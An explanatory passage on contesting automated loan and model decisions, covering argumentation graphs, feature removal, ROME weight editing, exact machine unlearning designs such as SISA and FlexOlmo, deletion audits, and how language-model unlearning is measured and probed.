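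Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024), in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, combine this with a language model. The model supplies the arguments, and a formal procedure draws the conclusion. One standard procedure, DF-QuAD, starts from an argument's own strength b and adjusts it for the combined strength of its supporters, S, and its attackers, A:

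- if A ≥ S, the new strength is b − b(A − S)
- if S > A, the new strength is b + (1 − b)(S − A)

For example, the claim that an applicant will repay a loan might start with a strength of 0.5. The argument that she saves every month supports it with strength 0.5, and the argument that she gambles attacks it with strength 0.8. The attack is stronger by 0.3, so the claim's strength falls to 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.35. If the lender requires 0.5, it refuses her.

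She now adds receipts from Lucky Dice, which attack the gambling argument with strength 0.9. That argument falls to 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.08, and the claim rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.42 = 0.71, so the lender approves her. But if the receipts had a strength of only 0.3, the gambling argument would fall only to 0.56, and the claim would reach just 0.47.

With this formula, strengthening an argument in her favour can never lower the result. Concept corrections can't guarantee this. Freedman and colleagues define formal properties of contestability and assess their system against them. When tested on deciding whether claims are true, the system was about as accurate as other ways of prompting the same models. That result may not carry over to loan decisions, which also involve a forecast.

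The arguments are the reasons for the verdict, because the formula uses nothing else. Their strengths are more doubtful. If a language model chooses them, an applicant's name or writing style could raise the gambling argument's strength from 0.6 to 0.8 without appearing anywhere in the graph. This is much the same problem as leakage, and a reviewer can test for it by rerunning the case with a different name. The applicant should be able to dispute a strength as well as add arguments.

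### Switching off a feature

A lender that already has an ordinary network can try to remove a bad influence from it. In the earlier example, a sparse autoencoder found a feature labelled "short-term lending" that contributed −0.22 to the translator's r. Setting that feature to zero would raise r from −0.3 to −0.08. If her named facts added up to 1.2, her total would then be 1.12 and she would pass.

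For a single case, this is a reasonable correction if the reviewer has confirmed that she has no short-term loans. Switching the feature off for everyone is a much bigger step, because it would also help people who do have such loans. Sometimes the aim is to remove a feature's influence for everyone, as when Karvonen and Marks neutralised the directions for race and gender in hiring models so that those traits would stop counting for any candidate.

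In a more debatable case, Sun and colleagues switched off the concept "overpriced" in a model that sorts restaurant and other reviews into positive and negative, on the grounds that ideas of a fair price differ between people and places. The change switched 2,726 test predictions from negative to positive. A second model judged that 79% of those reviews did say that something was overpriced, so the change mostly affected the intended reviews, but about one in five did not clearly make that complaint.

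The new predictions also matched the reviewers' own ratings less often. Before the change, the model had agreed with those ratings on 98% of 38,000 test reviews, so it had made only about 740 errors. At least 1,900 of the 2,726 changes must therefore have replaced a correct prediction with an incorrect one. That may be acceptable if you think price should not count, but accepting it is a choice about what the model is for.

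Madsen and colleagues found that subtracting a concept from Steerling-8B's output made some unrelated words more likely. For example, suppressing "academic and commercial publishing" promoted "problem" and "breakpoints". The concept had been making those words less likely, so subtracting it had the opposite effect. They solved this by lowering only the words that the concept had been raising. A lender that subtracts a feature should check for the same effect among customers who never had the feature.

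*Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) proposes that experts first remove unwanted concepts and developers then retrain the model to fit the experts' reasoning. Retraining lets the other weights adjust, but it could also let the removed information back in. A network that can no longer use gambling may learn to use late-night card payments instead, if they predict nearly the same thing.

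### Editing a fact in the weights

Some errors are facts that a language model has learned, such as the wrong date of birth that ChatGPT gave for a public figure. Model editing changes one such fact directly in the weights. A well-known method, ROME, comes from Meng and colleagues' *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). It treats one of the network's weight matrices, W, as a lookup table. A list of numbers k stands for the subject, and Wk carries what the model knows about that subject. To make the subject k* return a new value v*, the method replaces W with

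W′ = W + (v* − Wk*)(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

where C describes the subjects that typically occur in text. Multiplying W′ by k* gives exactly v*. But multiplying it by any other subject k also gives a new result, which differs from the old one by the same correction times

(k*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

This overlap is zero only if the network represents the two subjects as unrelated. If a namesake has an overlap of 0.2, a fifth of the correction goes to the wrong person.

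Small overlaps add up over many edits. Suppose each edit disturbs an unrelated fact by 1% of a full correction. After 1,000 edits, the total disturbance is about 32% of a full correction (√1,000 × 1%) if the edits push in random directions, and ten times a full correction if they all push the same way.

Experiments have found that edits can fail and can damage the model. In *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024), Gupta and colleagues edited models repeatedly with ROME and a related method. The models slowly lost earlier edits and general ability, then abruptly lost much more. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that single edits worked 38.5% of the time under realistic testing, compared with about 96% in earlier studies, and that the tested methods failed badly after only 1,000 successive edits.

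An edit can also be too narrow. If it corrects someone's date of birth, for example, it should also update their age. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen et al., 2023) found that editing methods often failed to update such related facts, and that putting the new fact in the prompt worked better.

A company with thousands of correction requests would therefore do better to keep the corrected facts in a retrieval store and edit the model only in rare cases. Editing would help little with the lender's r anyway, because the translator's problem is a pattern rather than a stored fact, and changing the pattern changes other people's scores.

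### One case or everyone?

A correction for one case changes the outcome for one person, and a correction to the rule changes it for people who never complained. The two are easy to confuse, because the same evidence can prompt either. The receipts from Lucky Dice could lead the lender to make any of these changes:

| Change | Who else it affects | Who might authorise it |
|---|---|---|
| Set gambling to 0 in her case | Nobody | The reviewer |
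| Stop treating the shop as a betting company | The shop's other customers | The team responsible for the model, after testing |
| Stop counting gambling at all | Everyone whose account shows gambling | Senior management, with outside scrutiny |

Suppose the lender has 1,000 applicants marked as gamblers, 50 of them because of the shop. Her receipts prove that the network is wrong about her and give good reason to doubt it about the other 49. They aren't evidence about the remaining 950. If the lender dropped the weight on gambling, each of those 950 would gain half a point, and some would get loans they could not repay.

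Correcting only her case is also unsatisfactory, because the other 49 would have to discover the same error themselves. After confirming what the shop sells, the lender should correct the concept for all 50 and rerun their decisions without waiting for appeals.

A loan officer can judge one person's receipts but sees too few cases to judge a rule. The team that maintains the model can test how a change affects past applicants, so it should be responsible for correcting factual errors like the one about the shop. Whether gambling should count depends partly on whether it predicts default and partly on whether it is fair to hold a legal pastime against someone, which can't be settled by testing accuracy. A refused applicant shouldn't have to win that argument to get her own case corrected, but she should be able to raise it, and consumer groups and regulators should be able to see the answer.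 If the law forbids using a characteristic, the lender has no discretion, and a court or regulator can impose the change.

Leofante and colleagues' proposal leaves partly open whether a successful challenge would change only the contested decision or also the rule behind it. If the system changed the rule automatically, one persuasive applicant would change lending policy for everyone else. Editing a language model's weights raises the same concern, even when the edit is to a fact about one person, because everyone who uses the model gets the edited weights.

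Whoever approves a change to the rule should record the reason, the test results and the number of past decisions it would have reversed. Some people will be worse off under the new rule, and they will need that record if they want to contest it.

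## Which training designs allow a person's data to be deleted exactly?

A former customer can ask a lender to remove her history from the data behind its decision rule, without contesting the rule itself. Some training designs make this quick enough to do on request. Deletion usually won't get her a loan, though, because the lender computes her score from the income, debt and transactions she submits now, and a model trained on everyone else's records will probably score them nearly the same.

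### Her old record and her new application

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, measured how much a training record affects the prediction for that same record. Their score for record i is

mem(i) = P(correct on i, trained with i) − P(correct on i, trained without i)

where the probabilities are over the randomness of training. If 80% of the models trained with a record predict its label correctly, and 50% of those trained without it do, the score is 0.3. Leaving out each record in turn would have taken millions of training runs. For ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, they instead trained 2,000 models on random 70% samples and compared the models that happened to include a record with those that didn't. About 32% of the records scored 0.3 or more.

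That figure probably overstates what deletion would do to a loan decision. A lender predicts two outcomes rather than 1,000, and memorisation mattered much less in a dataset of handwritten digits, which has few categories and many similar examples of each. The score also concerns a record in the training data, whereas a returning applicant has new payslips and another year of transactions.

Deleting one person's record can also change decisions about other people. *Leave-one-out Unfairness* (2021) describes an experiment that removed 100 people from the training data, one at a time, and retrained a small neural network after each removal with the same random seed. About 7% of people in German credit data and about 10% in US census data got a different prediction from at least one of the 100 retrained models. The share for any single removal is smaller, and nobody could have predicted whom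 a removal would help. In one case, removing a 39-year-old service worker reversed the prediction that a 51-year-old self-employed woman earned more than $50,000, although the original model had been 87% confident. Linear models changed far fewer predictions.

Deletion is more likely to matter when a record is wrong or rare. Feldman and Zhang found that the most heavily memorised photographs were atypical or mislabelled. Suppose a thief took out a loan in a customer's name and never repaid it, so the lender's training data pairs her ordinary bank history with "defaulted". The lender's network can fit that pair only by memorising it, and it may then give her a low score when she applies again with much the same history. Deleting the record would help her, as would correcting the label and retraining.

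Small groups are exposed in a similar way. Feldman and Zhang found 1,462 test photographs, 2.92% of the test set, for which a memorised training photograph strongly affected the chance of a correct prediction. For 1,298 of them, only one training photograph had such an effect. If the lender's data includes only one freelance translator with a certain pattern of income, her default could lower the next translator's score. If she repaid, deleting her record could lower that score.

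A person may also want her data deleted even if no decision was made about her, because a language model can reproduce text from its training data.

### What counts as deleted?

Let A(D) be the model that a training procedure A produces from data D, and let S be the records to delete. An unlearning procedure U starts from the finished model. It is exact if

U(A(D), S, D) has the same distribution as A(D \ S)

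where D \ S is the data without S. The definition compares distributions because training the same network twice can give different weights.

Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, give the usual relaxed version, called (ε, δ)-unlearning. Writing U for the unlearned model, it requires that for every set R of possible models

P(A(D \ S) ∈ R) ≤ e^ε · P(U ∈ R) + δ

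P(U ∈ R) ≤ e^ε · P(A(D \ S) ∈ R) + δ

For example, let R be the set of models that would refuse a particular applicant, and suppose that retraining without S produces such a model 30% of the time. If ε is 0.1 and δ is 0, the probability that the unlearned model refuses her is between 27.1% and 33.2%. Setting both ε and δ to 0 gives exact unlearning.

Both definitions allow the model to keep what it learned about people like her. Triantafillou and colleagues would therefore call this "untraining" and reserve "unlearning" for removing a whole pattern, so that the model matches one trained without any examples of it. The freelance translator would need the whole pattern removed, because the network learned from many customers how to treat irregular income.

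Differentially private training limits how much any single record can affect the model, so, as Triantafillou and colleagues point out, the model already meets the relaxed definition for one deletion and doesn't have to be changed when the request arrives. The guarantee weakens as requests accumulate. With an ε of 0.1 per record, 20 deletions raise ε to 2, and the applicant's 30% chance of refusal could then be anything from 4% to 91%. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, reject this approach as a substitute for deletion, because every record keeps some influence unless ε is 0, and at 0 the model can't learn anything. Limiting memorisation may also make a model less accurate about rare cases, which Feldman and Zhang's results suggest it needs to memorise.

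### Training in shards

Bourtoule and colleagues propose a design called SISA, short for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated. It works like this:

1. Divide the training records at random into shards, with each record in only one shard.
2. Train a separate model on each shard, with no exchange of information between them.
3. Within a shard, add the records in slices, and save the weights before adding each slice.
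4. To score an applicant, run all the models and take a vote or an average.
5. To delete a record, go back to the last weights saved before its slice and retrain that one model from there.

With 20 equal shards, a deletion affects one model, trained on 5% of the data. The lender can usually restart that model's training partway through, so with 50 slices per shard the expected work is about 3.4% of full training. It must also delete the weights it saved after training on the deleted record, because the record influenced them.

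The savings shrink when requests arrive in batches. If B randomly chosen people ask at once and there are S shards, the expected share of shards to retrain is

1 − (1 − 1/S)ᴮ

With 20 shards, this is 64% (about 13 shards) for 20 requests and 95% for 60 requests. The 95% figure fits Bourtoule and colleagues' finding that sharding saves time only up to about three requests per shard.

They tested the design with 20 shards of 50 slices each:

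| Task | Deletion requests | Speed-up over full retraining | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping records | 8 | 4.63 times | Under 2 points |
| Photographs of house numbers | 18 | 2.45 times | Under 2 points |
| ImageNet | 39 | 1.36 times | 19.45 points |

The ImageNet figure counts an answer as correct if the right category is among the model's top five guesses. Accuracy fell so much because each model saw too few examples of each category. Starting from a pretrained network limited the drop in accuracy on another image task, with ten shards, to about 4 points for the top guess and less than 1 point for the top five. However, deleting a record from a shard does not change the pretraining data.

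Sharding could be hard on unusual applicants for the same reason. If the lender has 40 freelance translators among its past customers, each of 20 models is trained on about two of them, perhaps too few to learn how translators' incomes work. The lender's average accuracy would barely change. Bourtoule and colleagues also consider putting people who are likely to request deletion into the same shards, which reduces retraining. They warn that people who get bad results from models may be more likely to request deletion, and that grouping them together could make predictions less fair.

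According to *Unlearning in LLMs* (Lizzo and Heck, 2026), sharded training is rarely practical for language models because it requires a special training process and much more storage.

### Subtracting one person from a total

Some models need people's data only in the form of totals, and deletion is then a matter of subtraction. Suppose the lender fits the 192 weights behind r by ridge regression, a standard method for linear formulas:

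w = (ZᵀZ + λI)⁻¹Zᵀy

Each row of Z holds one past customer's 192 numbers, y holds the outcomes, and λ is a fixed penalty on large weights. Because ZᵀZ and Zᵀy are both sums over customers, the lender can subtract one customer's contribution from each, solve the equation again, and get exactly the weights it would have got without her data.

Tavory, Gade and colleagues (2026) extend this idea to more flexible models in *Exact Unlearning via Quantized Sufficient Statistics*. They train a base model on a small random sample, usually at most 1% of the data, and sort all records into bins of similar cases. Each bin stores little more than a count and the sum of the base model's errors. To make a prediction, the software adds the average errors from the relevant bins to the base model's output.

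In a simplified version where each person falls into one bin, a bin might hold four customers with errors of −1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2. The average is −0.15, so the model lowers its estimate for everyone in that bin. If the −1 comes from the thief's unpaid loan, deleting it changes the average to about +0.13. In a bin of 1,000 customers, the same deletion would shift the average by about 0.001.

If the deleted person belongs to the small sample, everything has to be rebuilt. With a sample of 0.5%, that happens for one request in 200. Tavory and colleagues tested two versions on 15 datasets. The first deletes only the label, such as "defaulted", and keeps the rest of the record. This would suit the victim of the thief, who objects only to the label. The first version came within 2 points of SISA's accuracy on 11 datasets, and on tasks with few categories it handled deletions 4 to 483 times faster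 than SISA on average. The second version removes the whole record and loses more accuracy.

For r, neither method removes a customer's influence from the network that produces the 192 numbers. The lender pretrained that network on customers' histories, and subtracting someone from the totals doesn't change it. Feldman and Zhang found evidence that most memorisation happens in the layers before a network's last one. When they trained a network once on all the data and then retrained only its last layer on different samples, their method failed to detect the memorised records. A lender that refits only the 192 weights may therefore delete a customer exactly from the formula and still keep most of her influence. It could avoid this by pretraining the network on data that no customer can ask to have deleted.

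### Moving the weights in one step

Certified removal adjusts the finished weights and guarantees that the result is close to what retraining would have given. In a simple model, training ends when the records' pulls on the weights balance. Removing one record upsets the balance, and the weights have to move by roughly

w′ = w + H⁻¹g

Here g is the gradient of the deleted record's loss, which measures how that loss changes as the weights change, and H is the curvature of the total loss over the remaining records. The term H⁻¹g, called an influence function, estimates how much the deleted record affected the weights.

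Suppose the model is the average of 1, 2, 3 and 6, which is 3. To delete the 6, the lender computes g = 3 − 6 = −3 and H = 3, then adds g/H = −1 to the old average to get 2. This is exactly the average of the remaining numbers, because the curvature of a squared error is the same everywhere. In logistic regression, which lenders use to predict yes-or-no outcomes, the curvature changes as the weights move, so the result is slightly off. As Bourtoule and colleagues explain, a method by Guo and colleagues adds random noise to mask the remaining error. The method therefore gives an (ε, δ) guarantee.

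To know how much noise is enough, developers need a proven limit on the step's error. The proof relies on the loss being convex, or shaped like a single bowl, with enough curvature to give it one well-defined lowest point. A deep network's loss has many valleys, and retraining without one record might end in a different valley. Some directions are so flat that H has no usable inverse, and developers often stop training before reaching a minimum. The formula may still give a useful estimate, but nobody can certify it. *Causal Routing for Unlearning* (2026) accordingly calls such certificates impractical for language models.

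A lender could still use the method on the final 192 weights. Guo and colleagues handle more complex models similarly. According to Bourtoule and colleagues, their approach relies on networks that are either differentially private or pretrained on public data, which the guarantee doesn't cover.

### Removable parts in large models

Developers of large models can instead keep different sources of data in different parts of the network. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) built a language model this way in *FlexOlmo*. They trained a model with 7 billion weights on public text. For each of seven other datasets, such as news, computer code and Reddit posts, they then copied part of that model and trained the copy on that dataset alone, keeping everything else frozen. The finished model combines these copies, called experts, and a router chooses which ones to use for each piece of text. If a dataset's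 owner wants it removed, the developers delete the matching expert and that expert's entry in the router.

| | Public model alone | With all seven added experts |
|---|---|---|
| Average over 31 tasks | 42.4 | 52.4 |
| Mathematics | 8.2 | 48.5 |
| Programming | 1.1 | 17.2 |
| Writing news | 76.0 | 80.7 |

Removing only the news expert made the model worse at writing news and left its performance on unrelated tasks largely unchanged. In a smaller experiment with four datasets, the modular model averaged 47.8, modestly below the 51.5 of a model trained on all the data together with about twice the computation. A model trained on all the data with the same computation as the modular model scored 46.3.

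Shi and colleagues also tried to extract training text by giving models the opening words of 10,000 mathematical documents. After further training on the mathematics data, a copy of the public model reproduced 1.6% of the documents almost word for word, and the combined model reproduced 0.7%. The original public model, which had not been trained on them, reproduced 0.1%, apparently because some openings have an obvious continuation.

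An optional step that tunes the router weakens the removal guarantee. The developers pick public documents that resemble each private dataset and adjust all the router's entries together, so the remaining entries could keep a faint trace of a dataset after its expert is removed. Without this step, the model averages 51.3, so strict removal would lower the average by about one point.

Deleting a single person's data is harder, because this design removes data a whole dataset at a time. If a Reddit user wants her posts deleted, the developers have to drop the entire Reddit expert or retrain it without them, and training each expert took 50 billion tokens (fragments of words). If a news site quoted her posts, the news expert was trained on them too.

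With smaller modules, the part of a model that must be removed to delete a record holds data from fewer people. *Towards Scalable Exact Machine Unlearning Using Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2024) applies sharding and slicing to adapters, small sets of added weights that specialise a pretrained model. Deleting a record means switching off the layers that learned from it. *Exact Unlearning of Finetuning Data via Model Merging at Scale* (2025) merges up to 2,500 separately fine-tuned models, each of which could be trained on one client's data. Both methods apply only to the fine-tuning data.

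Sharing information between the modules tends to make them more accurate but harder to separate. The merging paper found that earlier techniques gained accuracy by sharing information across models, which can make exact deletion require too much computation. Its own technique avoids this and is 5–80% more accurate than plain merging. *Training-Free Dynamic Upcycling of Expert Language Models* (2026) describes the same tradeoff for weights averaged over several experts. It recommends keeping a removed expert's weights in the average unless perfect unlearning is necessary.

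Another design keeps what the model learns about individual records in a retrieval store. *Models Designed to Forget* (Laguna, da Silva Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026) describes an image classifier with a separate memory entry for each training image. The classifier labels a new image using both the image itself and the entries for similar images. Deleting an entry takes effect at once and doesn't require the original image. In the paper's tests, this worked better than methods that adjust a finished model. But the classifier's shared weights were trained alongside all the entries and may retain something from the deleted ones, so the paper does not claim a formal guarantee.

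A lender could make deletion from such a store exact by using a network that was never trained on its customers' data to look up similar cases. Suppose 5 of the 50 past customers most similar to an applicant defaulted, so the estimated risk is 10%. If the lender deletes the thief's defaulted loan and the next most similar customer repaid, the estimate falls to 8%. No other part of the system was derived from the deleted record. But the lender would have to keep every other customer's record available for lookup, and might lose some of the accuracy that it adopted r to gain.

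### How can an auditor check a deletion?

A customer who receives a letter confirming the deletion cannot verify it. An auditor with only the new weights can do little more, because different data can produce the same weights. The average of 2, 4 and 6 is 4, and so is the average of 2 and 6, so no one can tell from the average alone whether the 4 was included. Bourtoule and colleagues make the same point about neural networks. Each training step changes a network's weights by an average over a small batch of records, and a batch without the customer's record may produce almost the same change. A dishonest lender might therefore be able to write a plausible training log that omits her record. Thudi and colleagues argued in 2022 that an audit must therefore examine the procedure that produced the weights.

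Testing whether a person's record can be detected from the model's outputs can expose a failed deletion. Passing the test is only weak evidence that the deletion worked, because a record the model never memorised would probably have passed before the deletion too.

Bourtoule and colleagues assume that the organisation is honest and treat its training procedure as the evidence of deletion. An auditor who doesn't want to assume this needs the training code, the random seeds, the saved weights, the log of deletions and the list of records in each shard. The lender could give the auditor a cryptographic fingerprint of each list before training, so that the auditor could detect later changes. The auditor could then pick a few shards, retrain their models and compare the results. This is easiest when training is repeatable. *Leave-one-out Unfairness* made training repeatable for most of its small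 networks by fixing the seeds and turning off sources of randomness in the hardware. This may be harder for large models.

The other designs are simpler to check. With stored totals, the auditor can add up the remaining records and compare the sums with the totals. With expert modules, the auditor must confirm that the deployed model doesn't contain the expert and that the shared weights existed before anyone trained the expert.

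An audit should also cover old copies of the model. A lender needs the earlier version to rerun a contested refusal, but that version was trained on the data of people who have since asked for it to be deleted. The lender could use the old copy only for pending appeals and destroy it when the last appeal closes, and the auditor would need to check that it did.

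## Can a large model already trained be made to forget a person?

Sharding and removable experts work only if the developer sets them up before training. For a language model that already exists, the developer can usually offer only approximate unlearning, with no guarantee that it has worked.

In an invented example, a local news site reported that Nora Velling, the treasurer of a youth football club, had stolen €40,000 from the club. In fact, the bank had lost track of a transfer. The site withdrew the story, but a language model had already learned from it and now repeats the accusation. Velling wants the model to forget it. Editing the model would replace the accusation with a new fact, whereas unlearning would only remove it.

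### What do the methods change?

Most methods continue training the finished model, but with an unusual goal. The simplest is gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training. The developer collects examples that the model should forget, called the forget set, and minimises

E_forget[log π(y|x)]

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the model gives answer y to prompt x, such as "Nora Velling" to "Who stole the club's money?", and E_forget is the average over the forget set. The logarithm of the probability is −0.7 at 0.5 and −13.8 at one in a million. It has no lower limit, so training never reaches a minimum where it would stop.

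Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) call the result catastrophic collapse in *Negative Preference Optimization*. The model's general ability quickly dropped to zero and it began to write gibberish. Its forgetting also got worse after a brief improvement, because Zhang and colleagues measured forgetting by how closely the model resembled one never trained on the data, and such a model doesn't write gibberish. Developers often add a retain term, −E_retain[log π(y|x)], which is ordinary training on text that the model should keep.

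Zhang and colleagues' own method, negative preference optimisation (NPO), weakens the push as the answer becomes less likely. It minimises

(2/β) E_forget[log(1 + (π/π₀)^β)]

where π₀ is the probability under the original model and β is a setting. Unlike the first loss, this one can't fall below zero. Compared with gradient ascent, each example pushes on the weights with strength 2ρ/(1 + ρ), where ρ = (π/π₀)^β. The strength starts at 1. With β = 1, it is down to about 0.02 once the answer is a hundred times less likely than it was. Zhang and colleagues prove that collapse is exponentially slower under this loss in a simple model.

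A third approach works on the model's internal numbers instead of its answers. Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models*, describe RMU, which pushes the numbers for unwanted text towards a fixed random direction. Its loss is usually written as

E_forget‖h(x) − c·u‖² + α E_retain‖h(x) − h₀(x)‖²

where h(x) is the list of numbers at one layer, h₀(x) is the original model's list, u is the random direction, and c and α are settings. The later layers then receive noise when the text is about the theft. The second term protects other text, but a story about another club's treasurer may look similar enough to be scrambled too.

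Filters do not change the model's weights, so they have no training loss. A developer can add an instruction not to discuss Velling, or have software check each answer and remove the accusation before anyone sees it. Lizzo and Heck describe a related but more elaborate method, ULD, which trains an assistant model to remember only the forget set and subtracts its word scores from the main model's. Training the assistant minimises L_forget − βL_retain, where each L is an ordinary prediction loss. The developer has to run both models, and anyone who removes the assistant gets the original answers back.

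*Opt-Out* (2024) compared several of these methods for making Llama 3.1 8B, a model with eight billion weights, forget everything about a chosen entity. Higher scores are better in every column.

| Method | Forgetting | Knowledge to keep | Average of eight general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.5 | 51.2 | 64.7 |
| Instruction to refuse | 64.8 | 51.3 | 63.9 |
| Gradient ascent | 70.9 | 0.0 | 33.8 |
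| NPO | 89.7 | 0.0 | 37.5 |
| Gradient ascent with retain term | 77.1 | 45.7 | 61.5 |

NPO made the model forget the most, but it also erased what the model was supposed to keep. The instruction did almost no damage. Gradient ascent was usable with a retain term, but it lowered general ability by about three points. A developer might accept that loss once, but probably not for every person who asks to be forgotten.

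### How do researchers measure forgetting?

Two benchmarks from 2024 established how to test forgetting. TOFU uses question-and-answer biographies of 200 invented authors. Researchers fine-tune a model on all of them, try to make it forget 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors, and compare it with a model fine-tuned only on the rest. MUSE does something similar with news articles and books, and also tests whether the model can still reproduce passages and whether an outsider could tell that they were in the training data.

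According to *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026), a model usually passes TOFU if a statistical test finds no difference between the two models (p > 0.1). That is weak evidence when there are few questions, and the test for forgetting 1% of the authors uses only 40. The paper adds that a model that passes can still reveal the information in another language or under deliberate probing.

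Experiments with invented authors are clean because the model can't have read about them before. Forgetting is also easier to judge for them than for Velling. Nobody can afford to retrain a large commercial model without her data for comparison, and *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) notes that evaluations use proxies instead.

Some common measures of forgetting are unreliable. In *OpenUnlearning*, Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) trained 30 models that had learned certain TOFU facts and 30 that hadn't, then checked whether common measures could tell them apart. ROUGE, which counts words shared with the correct answer, scored 0.79. Given one model from each group, it would rank the two correctly 79% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. In a separate comparison of eight unlearning methods, a variant of NPO called SimNPO came first, though Dorna and colleagues caution that the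 ranking procedure has limitations.

*ShadowBench* (2026) shows how misleading word overlap can be. When its researchers tried to make a model forget Elon Musk, the model's score on ROUGE, a measure of word overlap, collapsed after one pass through the forget set. Yet the model still identified Musk from indirect descriptions almost every time, until its general ability broke down. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Pal, 2025) reports that multiple-choice tests also often overstate success, because they don't measure what the model writes when it answers freely.

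### Asking again

Most benchmarks take the model's single most likely answer. Chat products usually pick words partly at random, so a fact that the first answer omits may turn up in the tenth. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, measure this with

leak@k = E[max(S₁, …, Sₖ)]

where Sⱼ scores how much of the forgotten fact the j-th answer reveals. If every answer has a 2% chance of revealing it, the chance that at least one of k answers does so is 1 − 0.98ᵏ, which reaches 92% at 128 answers.

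They sampled 200 answers to each TOFU question from a model with one billion weights. The table gives the estimated percentage of questions for which at least one of k answers revealed the fact.

| Model | k = 1 | k = 16 | k = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 28.8 | 72.3 | 88.6 |
| NPO | 20.6 | 55.8 | 74.5 |
| BLUR-NPO, a later variant | 10.9 | 37.3 | 55.2 |
| Never trained on the facts | 16.9 | 44.7 | 62.2 |
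| RULE, their own method | 0.1 | 1.1 | 4.1 |

The fourth row is a baseline for the others. A model that had never seen the facts still produced 62.2% of them in 128 attempts, presumably by guessing, so only about 12 points of NPO's 74.5% are clear evidence of memory. BLUR-NPO produced fewer of the facts than the model that had never seen them. In an example from MUSE, the question was which number would replace bus route 666 to Hel, in Poland. The model that had not seen the article also produced the right answer, 669, within 64 attempts.

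RULE repeatedly samples answers during unlearning, adds the revealing ones to the forget set and trains against them. It also kept the highest score on other knowledge. But it trains on questions much like those in the test, so the result is weaker evidence about questions that nobody anticipated. After unlearning, the model also reveals the fact far less often than innocent guessing would, which could itself signal that someone had a fact removed.

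When the model could choose only from the most likely words, leakage on the TOFU benchmark stayed nearly flat no matter how many times the researchers asked. A company can impose that limit in its own product, but not on people who download the model's weights.

### Asking differently

Shah, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Unlearning Mirage*, use indirect questions to test whether a model has forgotten a person. Their software first queries the original model about the person and stores the replies as a network of linked facts. It then uses the links to build questions that take more and more steps to answer. "Who wrote *The Shining*?" leads to Stephen King in one step, while "Who wrote the book whose protagonist is Jack Torrance?" takes two because the book has to be identified first.

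Twelve unlearning methods were tested on Llama 3.1 8B, with well-known people as targets. On average, the model still correctly answered 20.1% of one-step questions, 27.0% of two-step questions and 33.9% of three-step questions. The original model correctly answered 98.6% of one-step questions and 84.1% of three-step questions, so about a fifth of its ability survived on one-step questions and about two fifths on three-step questions. ULD did best overall, but the model's accuracy after ULD also rose with the number of steps, from 11.2% to 28.1%.

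Shah and colleagues offer a possible explanation based on the model's layers. When a question is direct, the author's name usually appears in the middle layers, where unlearning has most of its effect. When a question takes two steps, the book appears in the early layers and the author later, through a route that unlearning may leave intact.

Aliases seem to matter less. Replacing the intermediate item's name with an alias raised accuracy on two-step questions by only 2.4 points. *Revisiting Who's Harry Potter* (2024) replaced the target's own name with an alias and found that most unlearning methods still worked.

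In the same experiments, the methods left part of the target in place and also removed facts related to it. Before unlearning, the model correctly answered 98.9% of questions about facts one link away from the target, such as the hero of a King novel. After unlearning, the average was 61.7%. Facts two links away survived slightly more often, at 67.7%.

Someone may also be able to work out a forgotten fact from other facts the model still gives. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Wei, Niu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which unlearning made a model unsure whether B+H Architects had created Brookfield Place in Toronto. But the model still linked the architects to a property company and that company to the building.

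Wei and colleagues chose 200 facts for each of two models. After unlearning, they asked the model to confirm or deny related statements drawn from a public database, and gave the confirmed ones to a second model, which rated from 0 to 5 how strongly they implied the forgotten fact. Effectiveness is the average of

(rating before − rating after) / rating before

so a fall from 5 to 1 counts as 0.8. In most settings, taking related facts into account lowered effectiveness by at least 20% compared with testing the target alone. One version of NPO on Llama fell from 0.69 to 0.59 while leaving 94% of the model's answers about neighbouring facts unchanged. A method called SCRUB fell from 0.96 to 0.66, and left only 15% of them unchanged.

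### Can a test put the answer back?

Researchers also try to recover material a model was meant to forget by training it a little further or by searching for input text that makes the model produce it. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) argues that these tests may teach the model the information they are meant to detect.

Researchers trained a model on multiple-choice questions about some of TOFU's invented authors, and it got better at answering questions about the others. The authors were unrelated, and the model had never seen the second group, so the questions must share patterns that help a model guess. Recovering "forgotten" answers after such training therefore doesn't prove that the model had retained them.

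Their argument about unlocking text starts with how much information such a text can hold. On a test of 1,300 questions with four options each, every answer takes two bits to specify, so getting 55% right takes about 1,430 bits. A hundred word fragments from a vocabulary of 32,000 can carry about 1,500 bits, which shows that the text could contain the answers but not that it does. For more direct evidence, they optimised such a text on a model that had overlearned a test, then gave the text to an ordinary model that had not been made to forget anything. The ordinary model's accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%.

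The measured accuracy also depends on the answer format. On one unlearned model, the unlocking text produced 53.9% accuracy when researchers compared the probabilities of the letters A to D, but 26.3% when the model had to write the answer out. Feng and colleagues recommend that a test add as little information as possible and match the way people will use the model.

By those standards, the evidence for shallow forgetting mostly holds up. Repeated sampling adds no information to the model, so it is a fair test if lucky guesses are subtracted. Shah and colleagues' questions contain a clue but not the answer. Wei and colleagues' design is weaker because each yes-or-no question states the fact it asks about, and someone without the database might not think to ask it. All three studies used models with at most eight billion weights, far smaller than the leading commercial ones, so the percentages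 may not apply to those.

### Velling's request

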